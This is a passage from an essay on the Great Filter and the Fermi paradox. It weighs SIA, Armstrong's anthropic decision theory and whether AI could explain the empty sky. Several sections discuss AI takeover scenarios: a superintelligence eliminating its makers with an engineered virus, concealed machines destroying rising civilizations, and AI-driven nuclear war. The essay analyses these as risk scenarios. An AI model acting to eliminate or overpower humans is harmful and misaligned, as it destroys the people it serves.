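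Consciousness seems to be the wrong test of whether machines would spread, because bacteria spread wherever they can without it. A machine only needs to repair and copy itself. Dougan's explanation therefore works only if nearly every dying civilization leaves no such machine behind, even though a shrinking population would have an unusually strong reason to build machines that maintain themselves.

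Other writers have argued that rational machines would choose not to expand. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* attributes a version of this view to a 2026 article by Popov. The paper agrees with him that prestige is a human motive for going into space, but argues that what is rational depends on an agent's goals. A machine that wanted to preserve life or knowledge, reduce the risk of extinction or observe rare biospheres would have good reason to send out probes, though it might do so quietly.

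Quiet expansion is a gap in the argument, because q counts only visible expansions. Machines that destroyed their makers and then spread without a trace would belong to the late filter. They would also have to leave planets like Earth alone, or we would not be here. This is odd, since a machine that killed its makers as a threat would have the same reason to kill the next civilization before it could build a rival. Perhaps such machines wait, as one commenter imagined, in outposts buried in every planet in the galaxy, and destroy a civilization only when it becomes able to remake the galaxy. That requires one early civilization with unusual motives, and machines that never fail or show themselves.

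AI could also strengthen a more familiar filter. It might help start a war that leaves no working machines, or it might enforce a ban on space colonization. Hanson's restrictive world government seemed unlikely to last for half a billion years, because people die and institutions change. Machines that copied their instructions exactly and checked one another for errors might enforce such a ban for much longer. This would explain how the ban could last, but not why almost every civilization would adopt one.

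SIA changes the probability of these outcomes very differently from that of a takeover by expanding machines. For example, suppose you start with the credences below about what happens to nearly every civilization at our stage, and each of the two late filters lets through only one civilization in ten billion.

| What usually happens | Before SIA and the empty sky | After |
|---|---|---|
| The civilization expands | 69% | close to 0% |
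| AI destroys it and expands | 20% | close to 0% |
| AI destroys it and stays at home | 1% | about 9% |
| Something else stops it | 10% | about 91% |

The chance of destruction by AI falls from 21 percent to about 9 percent, but all of that 9 percent comes from a kind of AI disaster that seemed very unlikely at first.

### Do the proposals for an AI filter meet the objection?

Garrett (2024), in *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare*, argues that AI advances faster than the ability to settle other planets. AI can improve at the speed of computing, whereas settlement requires overcoming energy shortages, the limits of materials and the harsh conditions of space. Superintelligence may be only decades away, while a self-sustaining settlement on another planet could take centuries. Garrett expects the same to be true of other civilizations,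 so they would develop AI while still living on one planet and would remain detectable for only about 100 to 200 years.

He then uses the Drake equation. With an astronomical factor of about 0.1 and an optimistic factor of 0.1 for life, intelligence and technology, the number of detectable civilizations in our galaxy is

0.01 × L,

where L is how long each one lasts in years. If L is 100 to 200, there are only one or two at any time. Radio searches would probably miss them, so their failure to find anything is no surprise.

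This explains the lack of radio signals, but not the lack of expansion. On Garrett's figures, a new civilization appears every century. At that rate, 50 million would have arisen in our galaxy over the last five billion years. If even one in a million had left behind a machine that spread between the stars, we should expect about 50 expansions, and each would have had plenty of time to cross the galaxy.

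Garrett describes two ways in which AI could end a civilization. In the first, rival groups give weapons to AI before it becomes superintelligent, and its fast decisions lead to a nuclear war that destroys both people and machines. This meets the objection, although it would have to happen almost everywhere. In the second, a superintelligence eliminates its makers, perhaps with an engineered virus, because they compete with it for energy and space. The objection still applies here because the superintelligence survives, and Garrett says that such a machine civilization would be especially well adapted to space and could spread throughout the galaxy. He treats the absence of civilizations on that scale as further support for a filter, and concludes that both the biological and the machine civilization die. But he does not explain what would kill the superintelligence after it has eliminated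 its makers.

His remedy has a similar weakness. He wants humanity to settle several planets so that the others survive if AI destroys one. That might help against a war or a virus, but it is poor protection from machines that travel through space more easily than people do.

Bailey, of National Intelligence University in the United States, arrives at AI mostly by ruling out other candidates for the filter. He cites an estimate that natural causes have less than a 1 in 14,000 chance of ending humanity in any given year. He considers climate change too slow to be the filter, since people have time to respond, and notes that humanity has so far survived nuclear weapons. That leaves technologies that are harder to understand and control. He adds that an AI would be like a second intelligent species, and points out that the Neanderthals died out after they met modern humans.

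Bailey's argument by elimination starts with too few candidates for the Great Filter. A low annual risk of extinction for an existing species is not evidence of how hard it is for life or intelligence to arise. Bailey rejects a rare origin of life on the grounds that Earth should be a typical planet, but that reasoning ignores the observation selection effect.

Bailey's account also fails to answer the visibility objection. He suggests that the filter may be an AI from elsewhere that moves through the cosmos, looking for resources and extinguishing any biological competitors who reveal themselves. If it takes resources wherever it goes, it should be visible, and it should not have left the Sun and the planets untouched. It might escape notice if it waited for competitors to reveal themselves, but it would then have to ignore the drive for resources on which his argument depends.

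Bailey thinks that finding an alien AI with no sign of its makers would support his view, but that depends on what the AI was doing. A defunct machine on a silent planet would suggest that such machines kill their makers and then stop working, but one spreading through a galaxy would show that something can get through the whole filter.

### Armstrong's dilemma

In 2014, Armstrong compressed the visibility argument into four sentences in *the great filter is early or ai is hard*:

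1. Once somebody develops AI, it could "easily" colonise the universe.
2. The Great Filter must therefore strike before a civilization can develop AI.
3. If AI is easy, we could already have built it, or could be about to.
4. So the filter must be behind us, unless AI is hard.

The post does not specify how hard AI has to be to build. Its difficulty can explain why we see no signs of alien civilizations only if AI is so hard that almost no civilization, however long it lasts, ever builds one capable of settling the stars, and if other ways of expanding also fail. A delay of a few centuries is not enough.

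By late 2026, this second half of the dilemma had become harder to believe. Bailey reported in 2023 that forecasters on the website Metaculus expected artificial general intelligence between 2026 and 2044, with a median of 2032, and AI systems have become much more capable since then. Those dates may be too early, but even an error of several centuries would not make AI hard in the sense the dilemma needs. The evidence is indirect, because systems that are good at computer tasks may not be able to run mines and build starships, and progress could still stall.

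Several commenters looked for a possibility between the two halves. One proposed that AI might be only 50 years away, but that civilizations tend to die just before they build it. Another doubted this, because different species would develop technologies in different orders. The destruction would also have to happen quickly. If 30 years separate our stage from AI, and only one civilization in 10¹¹ survives them, the chance of destruction must average about 57 percent per year. Humanity has survived for more than 80 years since it first built nuclear weapons. Only a danger that every civilization triggers at about the same point would be lethal enough. A commenter under Lewis's post suggested a physics experiment that every civilization eventually tries and that always wrecks the planet.

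Another commenter questioned the word "easily", arguing that if there is a Great Filter, something surprising must happen somewhere, so we should consider even unlikely explanations, such as a mistake in our understanding of astrophysics. This is a good point, and it is stronger under SIA because SIA can greatly multiply a small credence in a perfect barrier to travel.

The implications of AI progress therefore depend on what you already believe. If you thought the filter was early, AI progress gives you more reason to expect that humanity or its machines will reach the stars. If you accept SIA and began with some credence in each alternative, you will probably still expect a late filter, but think that capable machines are common and that something stops them from expanding.

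### A danger without being the filter

None of this shows that AI is safe. Lewis describes a universe where a planet has a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of producing intelligent life, and intelligent life then has a 1 in 10 chance of surviving the arrival of superintelligence. AI would contribute almost nothing to the Great Filter there, but it would still destroy nine out of ten civilizations.

If p is so small that nobody else exists, we should expect to see an empty sky whether the risk from AI is 1 percent or 90 percent. The empty sky would not be evidence about that risk, so we would have to estimate r by studying AI itself.

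*Why I am not too worried about AIpocalypse* takes the argument further than this allows. It argues that unless humanity is unique, some limit must stop a civilization's growth before it becomes visible, and concludes that there are good reasons to worry about the Great Filter but not about indifferent machines that seek resources without limit. That conclusion depends on the assumption that humanity is not unique. If you think there is a 50 percent chance that we are alone because the early steps are hard, and that r is 20 percent in that case, there is still a 10 percent risk from expanding machines, which few people would call negligible.

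Miller (2018), in *When two existential risks are better than one*, considers someone who has convincing evidence for both a deadly late filter and a deadly AI, but knows that at most one of them can be real. He finds that this person should possibly be more optimistic than someone with convincing evidence for only one.

A simple case shows how evidence of two dangers could be less alarming than evidence of one. Suppose you begin with a 20 percent chance that the filter will destroy humanity, a 20 percent chance that expanding AI will, and a 60 percent chance that neither will. Your methods for detecting dangers are either perfectly reliable or always indicate both. If they indicate only the filter, they must be reliable, and humanity is doomed. If they indicate both, they must be unreliable, because at most one of the two will destroy humanity, and you return to a 40 percent chance of disaster.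 Real evidence is rarely this clear-cut, and if the two pieces of evidence came from independent methods with unrelated errors, having both could easily be worse news than having one.

Doubt about SIA also limits how much comfort anyone can take from the argument. Suppose you are 50 percent confident in SIA and would put the risk from expanding machines at 20 percent if SIA is false. Even if SIA reduced the risk to zero, your overall estimate would still be 10 percent.

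## What the argument would mean for choices

Someone who accepts Grace's argument expects humanity to fail at something that almost every other civilization has failed at. They could try harder, try something different or give up. The right choice depends on whether any plan could still work, and on whether they care about other civilizations or only their own.

### Refuges and the ranking of risks

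Hanson argued in 1998 that the larger the remaining filter, the more careful humanity should be. In late 2010, some months after calling for refuges in *Very Bad News*, he went through the known dangers and set aside those that would leave visible traces, such as AI that expands into space. That left engineered pandemics, nuclear war, sudden extreme climate change, slow-spreading goo, hostile aliens and governments that end growth. He thought refuges would help against most of these, because a virus or a war cannot hunt down the last survivors. Because aliens could hunt them down, he also urged people to stop broadcasting into space. Refuges would do little against a permanent government, which he wanted people to try especially hard to avoid.

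Under SIA, risks that could be filters should also gain priority over risks that could not, according to a note under *Anthropic principles agree on bigger future*, Grace's summary of her thesis. The note gives AI as an example of a risk that becomes less of a concern by comparison.

However, a more probable danger does not always deserve more effort. Suppose you think there is a 2 percent chance that an engineered pandemic will destroy humanity, and that a research programme would halve it. The programme raises humanity's chance of survival by one percentage point. Now suppose you conclude from SIA that such pandemics destroy all but one civilization in ten billion. A programme that doubled humanity's chance of survival would then raise that chance by only one in ten billion. The danger is now almost certain, but the benefit to humanity of working on it is a hundred million times smaller.

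### Filter fatalism

Carl Shulman made a related argument in *Future Filter Fatalism* (2012). If almost all civilizations fail, he argued, they almost never adopt a plan that works, so our adopting a plan is strong evidence that it will fail. He compared humanity to a man who meets Death in Damascus and flees to Aleppo, where Death, having foreseen his escape, already expected him.

We can make this precise. Let f be the share of civilizations at our stage that adopt a plan, w the chance that a civilization with the plan expands, and u the chance that one without it does. Then

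q = f·w + (1 − f)·u,

so w cannot be more than q/f. The table shows this limit when q is 1 in 10 billion.

| Share of civilizations that adopt the plan | Highest possible chance that it succeeds |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1 in 5 billion |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 million |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 5 billion | 1 in 2 |

To expect a plan to succeed, you would have to think it very good and be very confident that hardly anyone else adopts it or anything equally good. Shulman allowed that such confidence might be reasonable if only a bizarre fluke had made the plan possible, but he did not think a common feature, such as awareness of the Great Filter, would justify it. Refuges are an obvious idea, so they don't seem to justify it either.

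Doing nothing is also a common strategy, so the same formula limits its success. If half of all civilizations adopt a plan, neither those that adopt it nor those that don't can have a better chance than 1 in 5 billion. It therefore does not follow that we might as well do nothing, although the word "fatalism" suggests this.

A plan can also greatly improve the odds of success and still almost always fail, as Shulman acknowledged. Suppose 1 civilization in 100 adopts a plan that makes expansion 100 times as likely. With q at 1 in 10 billion, the chance of success is about 1 in 20 billion without the plan and 1 in 200 million with it. If a successful civilization would eventually settle 10²⁰ stars with ten billion people around each, the plan adds about 5 × 10²¹ lives on average. Anyone who maximizes the expected number of lives should be willing to sacrifice a great deal for it. But this reasoning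 multiplies a tiny probability by an enormous stake, and someone who distrusts such gambles in general can reasonably decline this one.

Humanity also has less exotic reasons to keep trying. The formula applies only to visible expansion, so it doesn't limit how often a plan keeps people alive at home. Refuges could save nearly every civilization that built them, and the sky would look just as empty if the survivors stayed on their planets. The filter also might not be late. If there is a 10 percent chance that it is early, and a plan would then raise humanity's chance of success from 50 to 60 percent, the plan adds one percentage point overall.

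### Looking for an unusual plan

If common plans fail, it makes sense to look for uncommon ones. In *“Cheating Death in Damascus” Solution to the Fermi Paradox*, Turchin and Yampolskiy quote a 2017 article by Miller and Felton, who advise against "low hanging fruit" because earlier civilizations have probably tried any cheap plan that looks likely to work. Miller and Felton suggest using knowledge that earlier civilizations could not have had. For example, if nobody could have detected dark energy a billion years ago, it might be worth studying whether dark energy offers a way past the filter. Such knowledge could distinguish us from older civilizations, but not from the many that would be reaching our stage now.

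They also suggest that humanity should be slightly more willing to build a self-improving AI. A failed attempt might spread across the universe, and we see no such failures, so other civilizations may have neglected this route. This is a weak reason to take the risk, since the empty sky is no evidence about AI if the filter is early.

Turchin and Yampolskiy propose choosing at random, for example using a random generator to decide which technologies to develop or abandon. They recommend about seven random yes-or-no choices if 100 civilizations have already perished, because seven choices allow 128 combinations. If only one combination is safe, humanity's chance of survival is about 1 in 100. That is better than certain failure. But if a late filter had stopped ten billion civilizations, humanity would need about 33 random choices, and its chance of survival would be about 1 in 10 billion.

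Another problem with the proposal is that if every civilization chose at random, nearly all of them would die from bad choices, and randomizing would itself become the filter. Turchin and Yampolskiy recognize this and suggest tossing another coin first to decide whether to randomize at all. They also say that randomizing makes sense only if you are sure that other explanations for why we see no alien civilizations are false. Few people could be that sure, and if the filter is early, humanity would be abandoning useful technologies for nothing.

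### Choosing for everyone in your position

Under Grace's argument, billions of other civilizations may be in the same position as humanity, and some of their members may be reasoning as you are. Armstrong's *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* (2011) proposes a way to take them into account without first deciding between SIA and SSA. You ask which policy would have the best results if everyone whose decision is linked to yours followed it, rather than asking which world you are in.

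Armstrong illustrates the idea with Sleeping Beauty, who wakes once if a fair coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails. Each time she wakes, she can buy a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. At a price of £x, she loses x on heads, and on tails she gains 1 − x twice. If she wants the largest total, the expected gain is

½ × (−x) + ½ × 2(1 − x) = 1 − 3x/2,

so she should pay up to two thirds of a pound. If she cares about the average gain per awakening, she counts the tails gain once and should pay up to half a pound. She bets as a supporter of SIA would in the first case and as a supporter of SSA would in the second, but the coin has a probability of one half in both calculations. Only her values differ.

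Armstrong calls two decisions linked if only some combinations of them are possible. Identical copies of Beauty, for instance, cannot choose differently. He extends this to people who are not identical, as long as believing in the link would make it true. Two people's decisions are linked in this way if both accept that they will decide alike and therefore do. A shared belief that they will decide differently can be false, because they may still reason alike and make the same decision. An anthropic decision theorist accepts self-confirming links with anyone who would do the same, and then maximizes expected value using the ordinary probabilities of the possible worlds.

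Suppose two worlds have 10²⁰ stars each and the same product p × q, and you want as many civilizations as possible to flourish and expand. One policy would double every civilization's chance of expanding, and another would add one in a trillion to that chance.

| | Filter mostly early | Filter half late |
|---|---|---|
| p | 10⁻¹⁸ | 10⁻¹⁰ |
| q | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 billion |
| Civilizations at our stage | 100 | 10 billion |
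| Expansions added by doubling q | 1 | 1 |
| Expansions added by adding one in a trillion to q | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 100 |

A policy that multiplies q by a fixed factor does equal good in both worlds, because its benefit is proportional to N·p·q, which is the same in both. Each civilization benefits far less in the half-late world, but that world has far more civilizations. A policy that adds a fixed amount to q has a benefit proportional to N·p, so it does a hundred million times as much good in the half-late world.

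The results change if you care only about your own civilization, whichever one that turns out to be. Doubling q then adds 1 in 100 to q in the mostly early world and 1 in 10 billion in the half-late world, so doubling it matters a hundred million times as much in the mostly early world. Adding one in a trillion to q is equally valuable in both worlds.

Armstrong also describes a second kind of selfishness, in which someone cares about the civilization on Earth in particular and gives no value to a world where Earth never produced one. They would multiply each gain by the chance that Earth produced a civilization, so they would rank policies the same way as someone who values the total.

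Adding SIA to this method would count the other civilizations twice. SIA already makes the half-late world a hundred million times as probable. If you also credited yourself with the gains of every linked civilization, you would wrongly conclude that doubling q matters a hundred million times more in that world.

### What becomes of the doomsday conclusion

Armstrong says his theory removes the extra fear of extinction in the classic doomsday argument. It does not entirely remove the SIA doomsday conclusion, since someone who wants as many people as possible to win their bets will still bet on a late filter. *Anthropics and Fermi* applies the same idea to forecasts. It argues that alien life in our galaxy has no well-defined probability, but that we can score people's estimates for accuracy and either add up or average the scores in each possible world. Adding them gives SIA's answer, and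 averaging them gives SSA's. On this view, people who disagree about whether doom is likely are disagreeing about which score to improve.

A commenter objected that people care about what they will experience, not only about making good decisions. Someone who wants to know whether humanity will survive may find it unsatisfying to hear that the question has no answer until they say how they value other people's accuracy.

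Because their biology and history differ from ours, few aliens may reason as we do, so few of their decisions may be linked to ours. *Ranking explanations of the Fermi paradox* points out that even if only a tiny share of civilizations contain someone who reasons exactly as you do, that share reduces the gains equally in both worlds and cancels out of the comparison. This assumes a universe large enough to contain such people.

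### When the location of the filter matters

*Ranking explanations of the Fermi paradox* considers how to act from the viewpoint of someone who wants to reduce suffering and expects space settlement to increase it. At first, the essay used SIA, which turned a prior chance of only 1 in 1,000 that settling the galaxy is impossible into odds of about 100,000 to 1 that it is impossible. The essay still recommended acting as if the filter were early, because a settled galaxy would contain far more than 100,000 times as many beings as Earth.

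A 2015 update replaced this with Armstrong's theory. If you considered only your own planet, you would focus on possible worlds where civilizations are extremely rare, provided you found those worlds the most plausible. When you count everyone who reasons as you do, those worlds matter less because they contain so few such people. Additional civilizations stop helping once expansion has filled most of space, because they only take stars that others would have settled. The essay therefore suggests acting as if planets like Earth are rare in our region but exist not far beyond the space humanity could settle.

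Most work against catastrophes probably multiplies q by some factor. If a civilization has to survive a pandemic, a war and several other dangers in turn, its overall chance of survival is the product of its chances of surviving each one. Halving the failures at one step raises that product by the same factor however hard the other steps are. For this kind of work, a person who counts all civilizations can largely ignore where the filter is.

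A policy that added a fixed amount to q would have to bypass all the other dangers. If earlier civilizations followed the same policy, the empty sky limits how much it could add. In the half-late world, adding even one in a million to q would have produced about 10,000 visible expansions, and we see none. The addition therefore cannot be much more than one in ten billion, and an addition of that size would only double q.

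If the filter is a perfect barrier, no policy can increase q. SIA favours these worlds more than any others. They don't affect the choice between plans for reaching the stars, but they do affect the choice between helping the present and helping the distant future. A policy that helps a million people on each planet helps 100 million in the mostly early world and 10¹⁶ in the half-late one. According to the essay, a late filter therefore makes work with immediate benefits more valuable relative to work on the distant future, although the distant future may still matter more.

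The ranking of risks also depends on whether you mainly want civilizations to flourish in space or want to protect people alive now. Suppose your prior is 90 percent for an entirely early filter and 10 percent for one that is half late. SIA would turn this into odds of about a billion to one for the half-late filter, and the danger from AI that expands would seem negligible. But if you count all civilizations and want to multiply their chances of flourishing in space, Armstrong's theory gives the early filter nine times as much weight as the half-late one. AI then keeps most of the priority it had before you considered the filter. If you mainly want to protect people alive now, here and on other planets, the half-late filter far outweighs the early one, and disasters that leave nothing visible behind come first.
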